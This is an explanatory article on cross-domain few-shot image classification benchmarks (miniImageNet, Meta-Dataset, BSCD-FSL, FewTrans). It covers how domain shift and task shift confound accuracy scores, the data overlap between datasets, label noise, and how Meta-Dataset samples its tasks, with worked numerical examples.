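# Cross-domain few-shot learning benchmarks and how they measure the effect of domain shift

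## What a cross-domain few-shot test measures

Few-shot learning means teaching a model new classes from very few labelled examples, often one or five per class. It is useful when examples are scarce or only experts can label them. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) cites rare skin diseases and aircraft wreckage in satellite images as cases. Five images are too few to train an image network from scratch, so researchers first train it on a large collection of other images and then adapt it to the new classes. In cross-domain few-shot learning, the large collection and the few labelled examples contain different kinds of images. For instance, a network might learn from web photographs of dogs, boats and furniture, and then have to classify chest X-rays.

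Cross-domain few-shot benchmarks consist of many small classification problems, and the main result is a model's average accuracy over them. A low average may be due to the unfamiliar kind of image, the change of task, or both. For example, telling lung conditions apart may be harder for any model than telling dogs from boats. Anyone who builds or reads such a benchmark has to consider how much of a low score comes from the change in images and how much from the change in task.

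### The parts of a test

Researchers call one small test problem a *task* or an *episode*. For example, a task might have five classes of satellite image (forest, river, motorway, pasture and housing), with five labelled images of each. The number of classes is the *way* and the number of labelled examples per class is the *shot*, so this is a 5-way 5-shot task. The 25 labelled images form the *support set*. The *query set* contains more images from the same five classes, without their labels, and the score is the share of these that the model labels correctly. Random guessing would score 20% here and 50% in a two-class task, so the way alone can change a score considerably.

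A model trains on *base classes* from the *source* data and is tested on *novel classes* from the *target* data, which must not appear in training. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses miniImageNet, a set of 100 classes of everyday photographs with 600 images each, as its source. Training uses 64 of those classes (38,400 images), validation uses 16, and the remaining 20 supply same-domain test tasks. The cross-domain tasks come from three other datasets, of bird species, satellite images and skin lesions, and each task has five classes with 15 query images per class.

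Terminology varies between papers. *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) has a table of rival terms, in which "training set" means the base classes in two well-known papers and "training dataset" means the support set in a third. Guo and colleagues write "K-way N-shot" where most others write "N-way K-shot". Methods also differ in how they use the query images. Inductive methods label each query image separately. Transductive methods, such as the one in *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026), use all the unlabelled query images in a task together and exploit the way they group. This gives transductive methods extra information about the target, and their scores include the benefit of that information.

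### Training once, adapting to each task

The usual method has two stages. The first trains a feature extractor, a network f that turns an image into a list of numbers, on the base classes. One option is to train an ordinary classifier over all the base classes and then discard its last layer. *Meta-learning* instead divides the base classes into many practice tasks, each with its own support and query set, and trains the network to do well on each task's query images, so that it learns to learn from a few examples. The second stage uses the support set of a test task to build a classifier for the novel classes.

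The simplest way to build one is to average. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, represent each class k by its prototype cₖ, the mean of the features of its support images. A query image x then belongs to class k with probability

p(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

where the sum runs over all the classes in the task and d is a distance, normally the squared Euclidean one.

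A 2-way 2-shot task is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the two support images of class A have features (0,0) and (2,0), and those of class B have (5,0) and (7,0). The prototypes are (1,0) and (6,0). A query image has features (3,0), so its squared distance is 4 from A's prototype and 9 from B's, and

p(A | x) = e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.993.

The model answers A with a probability of 0.993. That probability depends a good deal on the scale of the features. Halving every coordinate lowers it to about 0.78 but doesn't change the answer, and accuracy depends only on the answer.

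Snell and colleagues also showed that this rule is a linear classifier. Expanding the squared distance and dropping the term that is the same for every class gives each class a score of 2cₖ·f(x) − cₖ·cₖ. In the example, A scores 6 − 1 = 5 and B scores 36 − 36 = 0, and the boundary between them is at 3.5, halfway between the prototypes.

A second approach keeps the feature extractor frozen and fits the weights of a linear classifier to the support set by gradient descent, whereas the prototype rule computes them from class averages. Chen and colleagues used the gradient-descent approach as their baseline, with 100 training steps per task.

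Fine-tuning adjusts the feature extractor itself, in all its layers or only the last few, so it can change the features, which prototypes and linear classifiers cannot. If a network trained on photographs gives two kinds of X-ray the same features, no prototype or linear weight on top of those features can separate them, but fine-tuning might. Because fine-tuning sets many weights from very little data, its results depend heavily on the learning rate and similar settings. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports that cross-validation, the standard way to choose these settings, fails when there are few examples per class. In its 1-shot test on a satellite dataset, the same pre-trained model scored from 42% to 71% across nine settings. A low score can therefore be partly due to the tuning settings rather than to either kind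 of shift.

### Domain shift and task shift

Write P(x, y) for the probability of drawing image x together with label y. Guo and colleagues define a domain as such a joint distribution, and they set two conditions for a cross-domain test. The distribution of the images alone must differ between source and target, Pₛ(x) ≠ Pₜ(x), and the source and target must have no class in common. The definition thus already contains two changes, and factoring the joint distribution gives each its place:

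P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

*Domain shift* is a change in P(x), the distribution of the images. *Task shift* is a change in the set of labels or in P(y | x), the rule for assigning them. *Deep Learning for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Visual Recognition* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, following definitions from Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning*. A change in the way or the shot also counts as task shift, although both numbers belong to the procedure for drawing tasks and do not appear in P(x, y).

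Domain shift and a change of task can each occur without the other. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The tissues and their names stay the same, but the new scanner's vendor and calibration differ, so its images look different and a system trained on the old scanner performs badly. This is domain shift with the task unchanged. Relabelling a set of dog photographs by breed instead of "dog" does the opposite, since the images stay the same but the classes become much finer. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), one of the field's founding papers, reported that its model did worse on a dogs-only test from ImageNet, the large photograph collection from which miniImageNet also comes.

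In practice the boundary is blurrier than the factoring suggests. The distribution of images is a mixture over classes, P(x) = Σ P(y) P(x | y), so exchanging one set of classes for another changes P(x) even when the camera, the lighting and the style stay the same. By the letter of the definition, every test with novel classes involves some domain shift. Authors deal with this in different ways:

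- Chen and colleagues put an asterisk beside ordinary few-shot tests, for a "minor" domain shift.
- Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, write Pₛ(x) ≈ Pₜ(x) for source and target classes from the same dataset. They call training on such a source in-domain pre-training, as opposed to out-of-domain pre-training on a different kind of image.
- Adler, Brandstetter and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning by Representation Fusion*, class new labels with similar inputs as a small domain shift, and the step from ImageNet photographs to grey X-rays as a "general" one.

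In this literature, "domain shift" sometimes includes the change of classes, so readers have to check how a paper uses the term. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, meaning a change in how the images look beyond what results from changing the classes. This shift is a matter of degree, and datasets with different names may not differ in this way. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues point out that some cross-dataset protocols treat miniImageNet and tieredImageNet as separate sources although both come from ImageNet.

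In the standard setting, either shift occurs between training and the test task, while the support and query images within a task come from the same distribution. *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation* (2021) argues that this rarely holds in practice, and studies tasks in which the query images have also shifted relative to the support images.

### How it differs from domain adaptation

Two older problems each involve one of the shifts. Domain adaptation adapts a classifier to new images of the same classes, as in the MRI scanner example. Ordinary few-shot learning tests new classes from the same dataset. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compare these problems with cross-domain few-shot learning, where both the dataset and the classes change.

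| Problem | Images | Classes | Target data for learning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | New kind | Same | Usually plentiful, often unlabelled | Same tissues, new MRI scanner |
| Ordinary few-shot learning | Same dataset | New | A few labelled examples per class | 64 miniImageNet classes for training, 20 others for testing |
| Cross-domain few-shot learning | New kind | New | A few labelled examples per class | miniImageNet for training, skin lesions for testing |

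One form of domain adaptation also introduces new classes, and Chen and colleagues give it the same ticks in their table as the cross-domain few-shot test. But most domain adaptation methods can use a large amount of target data, while a few-shot method has only its support set. The term "few-shot" doesn't guarantee new classes. Chen and colleagues mention a paper with "few-shot" in its title whose source and target classes are the same. Xu and colleagues treat that combination (new images, old classes, few examples) as a separate problem.

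### Why one accuracy figure is ambiguous

A model trained on miniImageNet might be tested on bird species or on satellite images, and researchers call both tests cross-domain. The bird photographs look much like the training photographs, but a model that learned to separate dogs from boats must now separate one species from another. The satellite images look like nothing in the training set, but forest and river differ so much in colour and texture that even poorly suited features may be enough to tell them apart. A low score on the birds would therefore be weak evidence that domain shift hurt the model, and a high score on the satellite images would be weak evidence that the shift was small.

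Chen and colleagues introduced the test from miniImageNet to birds as their cross-domain scenario. They also attributed an earlier difference between datasets to "domain difference", which they gauged by how far apart the classes lie in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. That distance is a property of the labels. Xu and colleagues similarly list "fine-grained" tests, whose target classes are subclasses of the source classes, as one of three kinds of cross-domain problem, alongside changes of artistic style and changes of imaging method. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* (2025) separates label differences from image differences more carefully. It sorts its targets into datasets whose images resemble natural photographs but need expert labels, and datasets whose image style is different.

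The hand-worked task shows how either cause can produce the same error. If class A and the query image, whose true label is A, stay the same but the support images of class B have features (4,0) and (5,0), B's prototype becomes (4.5,0). The query is now at a squared distance of 2.25 from B's prototype and still 4 from A's, so the probability of A falls to about 0.15 and the model wrongly answers B. The same distances and the same error could arise in two ways. The two classes may be hard for anyone to separate, like two species of sparrow. Or a network trained on X-rays might separate them easily, while this one, trained on photographs, never learned the relevant features.

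Theory offers only partial help. Xu and colleagues write the error of a cross-domain method as depending on a single distance Δ between source and target, and both the domain gap and the task shift feed into Δ. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues borrow a bound from domain adaptation that does give the images a term of their own:

target error ≲ source error + ½ · (discrepancy between source and target features) + residual

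The discrepancy compares only the images, as the network represents them. The residual covers any other mismatch between source and target, presumably including a difference in classes. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues caution that such bounds do not directly cover tests with disjoint classes, and they use theirs as a guide to the factors involved. Even if the bound applied directly, it would limit the total error, and an accuracy figure does not show how that total divides among the terms.

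A target dataset can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the source, so *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (2022) treats similarity to the source and difficulty as separate properties of a dataset. Measuring the effect of domain shift alone requires at least one more score for comparison, from a test that changes the images but keeps the classes and the rest of the task the same.

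## Choosing the source and target datasets

Researchers usually build cross-domain benchmarks from existing datasets made for other purposes, so cameras, classes and labelling mistakes all change together from one dataset to the next. The choice of datasets therefore determines how much domain shift and task shift a test contains. Since 2019 the main benchmarks have grown from one target dataset to ten or more, usually because a new group of researchers found something missing from the earlier ones.

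### Birds, cars, places and plants

In 2019, Chen and colleagues trained few-shot methods on miniImageNet and tested them on novel classes from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They wanted to see whether methods that did well on miniImageNet's own test classes would also do well on another dataset, and many did not. With only one target dataset, though, nobody can tell whether the results apply to new domains in general or only to birds.

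*Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Learned Feature-Wise Transformation* (Tseng et al., 2020) used four target datasets, CUB (birds), Cars (car models), Places (kinds of scene) and Plantae (plant species). In one experiment, Tseng et al. trained on miniImageNet alone and tested on each of the four. In another, they held out one of the four as the target and trained on miniImageNet and the other three, so a model tested on plants had learned from everyday objects, birds, cars and scenes. This tests whether a more varied source prepares a model for a kind of image absent from training. miniImageNet was never the target because they used its validation classes to pick the best point in training.

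| Dataset | Training classes | Validation classes | Test classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 64 | 16 | 20 |
| CUB | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Cars | 98 | 49 | 49 |
| Places | 183 | 91 | 91 |
| Plantae | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The splits of miniImageNet and CUB follow earlier papers, and Tseng and colleagues split the other three datasets at random. When CUB is the target, the test tasks draw on its 50 test species, and its 100 training species go unused. A researcher can train a second model on those 100 species and test it on the same 50 to measure how hard the test tasks are for a model that has already learned from birds.

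Xu and colleagues classify this group of targets as fine-grained, which fits species and car models better than kinds of scene. All four targets consist of ordinary photographs, as miniImageNet does, so the main change is in the classes. Guo and colleagues objected to targets like these for that reason, arguing that useful knowledge may still transfer between sets of natural photographs, and that a method that succeeds there may fail on satellite or medical images.

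### Meta-Dataset

Most few-shot learning papers at the time relied on miniImageNet and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. In *Meta-Dataset*, Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) argued that recent methods scored too similarly on both for the comparisons to be informative, and that these benchmarks tested new classes only from the dataset used in training. Their benchmark combines ten existing datasets, which they chose because they were free and easy to obtain, covered both natural and human-made things, and differed in how finely they divided their classes.

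| Dataset | Images | Classes | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs | 1,000 | Training, validation, test |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters | 1,623, from 50 alphabets | Training, validation, test |
| Aircraft | Photographs cropped to the aircraft | 102 | Training, validation, test |
| Birds (CUB) | Uncropped photographs | 200 | Training, validation, test |
| Textures | Photographs of surfaces | 47 | Training, validation, test |
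| Quick Draw | Black-and-white drawings by players of an online game | 345 | Training, validation, test |
| Fungi | Photographs of wild mushrooms | Nearly 1,500 | Training, validation, test |
| VGG Flower | Photographs | 102 | Training, validation, test |
| Traffic Signs | Photographs of German road signs | 43 | Test only |
| MSCOCO | Objects cropped from Flickr photographs | 80 | Test only |

The eight datasets used in training each split their classes roughly 70% / 15% / 15% between training, validation and test. Triantafillou and colleagues split ImageNet's classes by their position in the WordNet hierarchy rather than at random. Every class under "carnivore" went to validation and every class under "device" went to test, which left 712 classes for training, 158 for validation and 130 for test.

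A random split of ImageNet classes could put one breed of dog in the training set and another in the test set. The WordNet split prevents this, so the test classes differ more in meaning from the training classes, though the images still come from the same collection of photographs. Triantafillou and colleagues also kept Omniglot's original split by alphabet instead of using a later split by character, so a model is never tested on letters from an alphabet it trained on.

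The training source determines which Meta-Dataset test sets count as new domains. The benchmark allows training on either ImageNet's training classes alone or the training classes of eight datasets. A model trained on all eight is tested on new classes in Birds and Aircraft, but it has already learned from other pictures of birds and aircraft. Only Traffic Signs and MSCOCO are excluded from its training.

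Later papers added MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of everyday things) for testing only. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (Li, Liu and Bilen, 2021) reports results on all thirteen datasets and separates "seen" from "unseen" domains.

| Training source | Test sets from a seen domain | Unseen, original ten | Unseen, with the three additions |
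|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| All eight datasets | 8 | 2 | 5 |

When a model has trained on all eight seen datasets, an average over all thirteen test datasets gives more weight to seen domains than to unseen ones. Li and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, URL. Both average 80.4% on the eight seen datasets, but on the five unseen ones their method averages 78.1% and URL averages 70.6%. Averaging over all thirteen datasets reduces this gap from 7.5 points to 2.9.

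An "unseen" dataset is one that wasn't used in training, but it can still resemble the datasets that were. MNIST's digits look much like Omniglot's characters. MSCOCO and the two CIFAR sets show everyday objects and animals, as ImageNet does, although CIFAR's images are much smaller. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also resemble each other closely, so the five-dataset average counts one kind of image twice.

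Guo and colleagues were too sweeping when they criticised Meta-Dataset as limited to natural images, with base and novel classes from the same domain. Its Omniglot and Quick Draw datasets contain no photographs, and a model trained only on ImageNet is tested on nine other datasets. But the criticism fits results from using all eight training datasets, and the collection has no medical or satellite images.

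### BSCD-FSL

Guo and colleagues built their own benchmark, BSCD-FSL (Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning), to fill that gap. They picked four targets from fields where labelled examples are difficult or expensive to collect, and ordered them by how far they lie from natural photographs. Three criteria set the order:

- Perspective distortion, meaning that nearer things look larger. A satellite looking straight down produces almost none.
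- Semantic content, meaning whether the images show natural scenes.
- Colour depth, meaning whether the images have three colour channels or only one.

| Target | Images | Perspective distortion | Natural scene | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | Photographs of diseased plants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images of land | No | Yes | Yes |
| ISIC | Dermoscopic (magnified) images of skin lesions | No | No | Yes |
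| ChestX | Chest X-rays | No | No | No |

Each step down the table removes one more property, so the four targets don't vary the criteria independently. Guo and colleagues call the criteria orthogonal, and in principle they are independent, since a grey photograph of a street would lose colour and keep the rest. But no dataset in the benchmark lacks only colour, so if scores fall from ISIC to ChestX, the benchmark cannot show whether grey images, a different body part or a harder diagnosis is responsible.

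The criteria also take no account of the task, such as how many classes a dataset has or how finely it divides them. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell in the order of the table, and took this as support for their design. But they also note that humans have trouble with new categories in dermatology and radiology, the fields that supply the two most distant targets. If the tasks got steadily harder down the table, accuracy would fall in the same way without any effect of domain shift.

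Choosing the source dataset also takes care. Guo and colleagues name ImageNet as the source in their overview of the benchmark, but in the main experiments they trained on the 64 base classes of miniImageNet, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A later researcher who starts from a network trained on all of ImageNet and compares the result with the original scores has changed the source as well as the method.

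### FewTrans

By the 2020s many researchers no longer trained a source model themselves but downloaded a large pre-trained one. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* introduced FewTrans (2026) for this situation. Its builders started from more than 40 candidate datasets in VTAB (a benchmark of 19 varied image tasks), in Meta-Dataset and in papers on models that learn from images and text together. They applied four filters:

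- Every dataset must have class names in ordinary language, because models such as CLIP compare an image with the name of each class. This removed datasets whose classes have only numbers or abstract codes.
- Where several datasets cover the same ground, one stays. CIFAR-100 stayed and CIFAR-10 went.
- Datasets on which current models already score close to the maximum go, among them Oxford Pets, Food101 and Caltech101.
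- Datasets with many wrong labels or outliers go, most notably Stanford Cars.

Only the second filter directly concerns the range of image domains. The third selects datasets that are hard for current models, so the average score on FewTrans is lower by design, and a low score there is weak evidence of domain shift. This filter also makes the selection depend on when it was made, since the next generation of models may score close to the maximum on a dataset that is hard for current ones.

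The builders also set aside about a fifth of each dataset's classes. They call these classes "novel" and the rest "base", but not in the usual sense. The few-shot tasks take both their support and query images from the "base" classes. The builders use the "novel" classes to test whether a CLIP-like model, after adapting to the "base" classes, can recognise the "novel" ones from their names alone.

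| Dataset | Images | Classes for few-shot tasks | Classes tested by name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 712 | 288 |
| DTD (Textures) | Photographs of surfaces | 37 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 80 | 20 |
| VGG Flowers | Photographs | 82 | 20 |
| UCF-101 | Frames from videos of human actions | 81 | 20 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 6 | 4 |
| Quick Draw | Black-and-white drawings | 276 | 69 |
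| Fungi | Photographs of mushrooms | 1,115 | 279 |
| Plant Disease | Images of diseased plants | 30 | 8 |
| Aircraft | Photographs | 80 | 20 |

UCF-101 consists of videos, and two frames from the same clip are nearly identical. If one were in a task's support set and the other in its query set, a model could classify the query correctly just by matching the two frames. The benchmark's builders therefore took frames from separate clips.

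FewTrans does not specify a source dataset, so whether any one of its ten datasets is cross-domain depends on what the model being tested has already trained on.

### Data for tuning

A benchmark also needs data for choosing the learning rate and similar settings. Triantafillou and colleagues tuned these only on ImageNet's 158 validation classes, reasoning that performance on ImageNet was known to be a good guide to performance on other datasets. Guo and colleagues doubted that source data would work for tuning when the target looks drastically different. They left the question open but suggested that datasets similar to the target might work better.

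The FewTrans benchmark provides some evidence that settings chosen on one dataset can suit another badly. In tasks with one example per class, the best number of training passes for a small version of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, was 10 on UCF-101 and 50 on Plant Disease.

Tuning on a large labelled set from the target would avoid the mismatch, but a real few-shot user would not have those labels. FewTrans averages the predictions of models fine-tuned under a range of settings, centred on values from a separate dataset, instead of choosing a single best setting.

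### Shared classes and shared images

A cross-domain test requires source and target to have no class in common, but collections of public datasets often break this rule. ImageNet-Sketch is the clearest example, since its 50,000 sketches cover all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet. FewTrans includes results on it for several models trained on ImageNet-1K. Because these models trained on photographs of the same classes, the sketches change the images but not the classes. This makes the dataset more useful than most for measuring domain shift, but averaging its results with those from nine other targets removes that advantage.

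Partial overlap between source and target classes is easier to miss than full overlap. ImageNet and MSCOCO both have classes for zebras, bananas and pizza. Meta-Dataset holds out ImageNet's carnivores and devices and trains on the rest, so a task drawn from MSCOCO may present zebras as a new class to a model already trained on them. ImageNet also includes the indigo bunting, one of CUB's 200 species. This overlap raises scores and makes the domain shift look smaller than it is. It shows up as much higher scores on the shared classes than on similar classes in the same dataset. A benchmark builder can check for it by comparing the two lists of class names, then rerunning the test without the shared classes.

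Datasets can also share images. While building Meta-Dataset, Triantafillou and colleagues found 43 ImageNet images that were also in Birds (CUB) and 378 that were also in Caltech-101 or Caltech-256. They removed these from ImageNet and published the list. A researcher who pairs an unfiltered copy of ImageNet with CUB will still have the 43 duplicates. These are few across CUB's 200 species and probably matter less than the overlap in classes, but with one support image per class, a single duplicate can determine the result of a task.

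Larger leaks occur when researchers train on one benchmark and test on another. Five of FewTrans's ten datasets (Aircraft, Textures, Quick Draw, Fungi and VGG Flower) are also in the original Meta-Dataset, but the two benchmarks split the classes differently. Meta-Dataset trains on about 71 of the 102 flower classes, and FewTrans draws its few-shot tasks from 82 of them, so at least 51 classes must be in both groups. A model trained on all of Meta-Dataset would therefore be tested on flower classes it had seen in training. Unusually good scores on the five shared datasets, alongside ordinary scores on EuroSAT or UCF-101, would be a sign of this leak.

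*Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021) merges VTAB with Meta-Dataset, which required resolving overlaps between the tasks of one and the source datasets of the other. Shared datasets cause a milder problem even without leakage, because a method that does well on both Meta-Dataset and FewTrans has partly passed the same test twice.

### ImageNet weights and Meta-Dataset

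Many researchers start from a network pretrained on all of ImageNet-1K. Meta-Dataset splits the same 1,000 classes into 712 for training, 158 "carnivore" classes for tuning and 130 "device" classes for testing, so such a network has already trained on the tuning and test classes.

Triantafillou and colleagues used pre-trained weights in some runs, but they trained those weights themselves on only the 712 training classes. With downloaded weights trained on all of ImageNet, the ImageNet column of a Meta-Dataset table measures how well the network recognizes classes it already learned from hundreds of images each, rather than how well it learns from few examples. The 20 test classes of miniImageNet have the same problem.

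A network pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes has already been trained on the benchmark's ImageNet test classes, so its advantage looks especially large on ImageNet compared with the other test sets. Estimating the size of this advantage fairly requires two networks of the same design, one trained on the benchmark's 712 training classes and the other on all 1,000, because the larger training set may also improve performance on classes that neither network was trained on. Where only downloaded weights are available, leaving the ImageNet column out of the average removes the most direct leak, but not the overlap with MSCOCO or Birds.

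### Wrong labels

FewTrans excluded Stanford Cars for its mislabelled images and outliers, but Tseng and colleagues use the dataset, which they call Cars. The label errors further lower scores that are already low because the 196 car models are hard to tell apart.

In a few-shot test, mistakes in the support set do more damage than their number suggests. Suppose 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong and the errors fall at random. A 5-way 1-shot task has five support images, and the chance that at least one of them is wrong is

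1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

In nearly a quarter of the tasks, the only example of one class is misleading. With five images per class, a single bad image shifts the class average by a fifth of the distance between that image and the average of the correct ones, which is often harmless. Wrong labels among the query images lower measured accuracy at any number of shots, because a model that correctly identifies a mislabeled car is marked wrong.

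Noise of this kind keeps scores on the dataset low for every method and every source, even after training on other car models from the same collection. Without that in-domain score for comparison, a reader could easily attribute the whole drop in performance to the shift from everyday photographs to cars.

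## Drawing the test tasks

After choosing the datasets, a benchmark builder needs a program that draws small tasks from them. The program sets how many classes each task has, which classes they are, and which images go into the support and query sets. These choices can change a model's score on a dataset by 20 points or more, even though the kind of image stays the same.

### Fixed and variable tasks

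Most papers use a fixed design in which each task has five random classes, with one or five support images and 15 query images per class, and report the average accuracy over about 600 tasks. Because the task size is the same for every dataset, the number of classes or support images cannot explain why accuracy is lower on one dataset than on another.

Real problems rarely come in this form, though. A botanist might have 30 species to tell apart, with 50 photographs of one and two of another. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that nobody can generally know in advance how many classes and examples a user will have, so a method should do well across a range of both. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, which introduces the FewTrans benchmark, makes a related criticism of tests of large pre-trained models. These tests often put all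 of a dataset's classes into every task, so they don't show whether a model can separate a small group of similar classes. Almost all of them also give every class the same number of support images.

### Meta-Dataset's sampler

Meta-Dataset varies the way, shot and class balance across tasks. Its sampler picks a dataset uniformly at random and takes all of a task's classes from it. For testing, it draws 600 tasks from each dataset, and the benchmark reports a separate score for each dataset.

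Next it picks the number of classes N uniformly between 5 and 50, or between 5 and the number of test classes if the dataset has fewer than 50. It then picks N classes at random. ImageNet and Omniglot have their own rules for this step.

The query set comes next. If class c has n_c images, every class contributes the same number of query images:

q = min{10, min_c ⌊0.5 · n_c⌋}

The smallest class therefore limits the number of queries from every class. If it has 12 images, each class supplies six queries. Triantafillou and colleagues balance the query set because they care equally about every class in the task.

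The sampler then sets a total size for the support set, using a random multiplier β between 0 and 1:

S = min{500, Σ_c ⌈β · min(100, n_c − q)⌉}

A small β produces a task with very few examples even when the dataset has plenty. Rounding up guarantees at least one image per class.

Finally, the sampler divides this total among the classes roughly in proportion to their size:

R_c = exp(α_c) · n_c / Σ_j exp(α_j) · n_j

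k_c = min{⌊R_c · (S − N)⌋ + 1, n_c − q}

Here k_c is the shot of class c. The random number α_c lies between log 0.5 and log 2, so exp(α_c) scales the class's size by a factor between 0.5 and 2.

Suppose a task has five classes with 600, 300, 100, 60 and 40 images, and β is 0.3. Half of the smallest class is 20 images, which is above the limit of 10, so each class supplies 10 queries. The table gives the rest of the calculation, with every α_c set to 0 to leave out the random variation in the shares.

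| Class | Images | Left after queries, at most 100 | Times 0.3 | Share R_c | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 100 | 30 | 54.5% | 58 |
| B | 300 | 100 | 30 | 27.3% | 29 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 27 | 9.1% | 10 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 15 | 5.5% | 6 |
| E | 40 | 30 | 9 | 3.6% | 4 |
| Total | 1,100 | | 111 | 100% | 107 |

The sampler aims for 111 support images. It reserves one for each class and divides the other 106 by share, rounding down, which leaves four unassigned. The random multipliers can change the split considerably. If they halve class A's size and double class E's, the two classes get 38 and 11 shots. If they instead double A's and halve E's, the classes get 76 and 2.

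The limit of 100 images per class applies only when calculating the total and does not cap the final shots. With β = 1, the same five classes would give a total of 370, of which class A would receive 200.

FewTrans also varies the number of classes and shots and allows imbalance, but it is intended for smaller support sets. The FewTrans paper criticises Meta-Dataset for "excessive sample counts" and describes few-shot problems as usually having fewer than 10 or 20 examples per class. By that standard, classes A and B in the worked task are not few-shot.

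### Class imbalance

In the worked task, class A supplies 58 of the 107 support images. A classifier that always answered A would be right on 54% of the support set but only 20% of the query set, since the queries are balanced. Classifiers fitted by gradient descent can drift towards predicting the larger classes. Prototype methods are less affected because they represent each class by one average, however many images it has, although an average of four images is less reliable than an average of 58.

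Triantafillou and colleagues made the number of shots depend on class size, on the hypothesis that a dataset's class sizes roughly match how often the classes occur in the world. That is plausible for some datasets but clearly wrong for others, such as Aircraft and Omniglot, whose creators chose to include exactly 100 and 20 images per class. In these two datasets, the only imbalance comes from the random multipliers, which can make one class's share at most about four times another's. In Traffic Signs or Fungi, natural differences in class size add to this, so the degree of imbalance differs between datasets for reasons unrelated to how the images look.

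### Drawing related classes

Five random ImageNet classes might be a guitar, a bus, a toaster, a spider and a church, which are much easier to tell apart than five stringed instruments. For ImageNet, the sampler therefore uses the WordNet hierarchy. It picks a random branching point with between 5 and 392 classes beneath it and uses all of those classes, or a random 50 if there are more than 50. Lower branching points give fewer and more closely related classes than higher ones. The upper limit of 392 is the smallest that lets every class appear in some task.

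For Omniglot, the sampler picks one alphabet and draws all of a task's characters from it. The more common practice is to pool the characters of all alphabets, so one task can mix very different scripts.

Triantafillou and colleagues tested whether finer tasks are harder. They drew pairs of ImageNet classes and measured how far up the hierarchy each pair first shares an ancestor. They found no significant trend among the test classes. Among the training classes, closer pairs did seem harder, but the models had trained on those classes, so this is weak evidence about new ones.

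*Expert Training* (2020) gives clearer evidence, from test classes chosen by meaning in the tieredImageNetSketch dataset. The meta-learning method Meta-SGD scored 67.5% on random 5-way 5-shot tasks, 81.9% on tasks with semantically easy combinations of classes, and 58.6% on semantically hard ones. The 23-point gap between easy and hard tasks arose with the same dataset, model, way and shot.

### More classes and more examples

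Triantafillou and colleagues found that accuracy falls as a task gains classes. They also measured the precision for each class, which is the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it. Precision rises with the number of shots, or examples per class, but at different rates for different methods.

Prototypical Networks did best with very few examples and then levelled off. So did Proto-MAML, a method that starts its last layer from the prototypes and then adjusts the network by gradient descent on the support set. Three other methods started lower and improved faster:

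- the fine-tuning baseline
- MAML, which meta-learns starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task
- Matching Networks, which label a query by a vote of the support images, weighted by similarity

Average accuracy over Meta-Dataset's tasks combines these regimes, so which method ranks first can depend on how many low-shot tasks the sampler produces. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy by way and by shot alongside the main table.

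Li and colleagues provide a useful check because they tested the same methods on three kinds of task. Their own method fits small adapter layers to each support set, whereas the earlier URL method keeps its feature extractor fixed and learns only a linear transformation of the features. The table gives average accuracy on the five unseen datasets.

| Tasks | URL | Adapters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
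| Meta-Dataset's standard sampler | 70.6% | 78.1% | 7.5 |
| Varying way, 5 shots | 65.2% | 71.4% | 6.2 |
| 5-way 1-shot | 62.4% | 63.4% | 1.0 |

On Traffic Signs, the adapters lead by 19.5 points under the standard sampler but trail by 0.7 points with one example per class. Most of the benefit of adapting the features to a new domain therefore depends on having more than one example per class. The support set in the 5-way 1-shot tasks is too small for the adapters to help, so someone who read only those results might wrongly conclude that the domain shift can't be corrected.

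### How the sampler adds task shift

The sampler takes its limits from each dataset, so its tasks differ between datasets. The class counts that Triantafillou and colleagues publish with their code show how much the number of classes varies. The table leaves out ImageNet and Omniglot, which have their own rules. Its last column gives the average accuracy of random guessing, the average of 1/N over the possible numbers of classes N.

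| Dataset | Test classes | Way | Average way | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 7 | 5–7 | 6 | 17.0% |
| Aircraft | 15 | 5–15 | 10 | 11.2% |
| VGG Flower | 16 | 5–16 | 10.5 | 10.8% |
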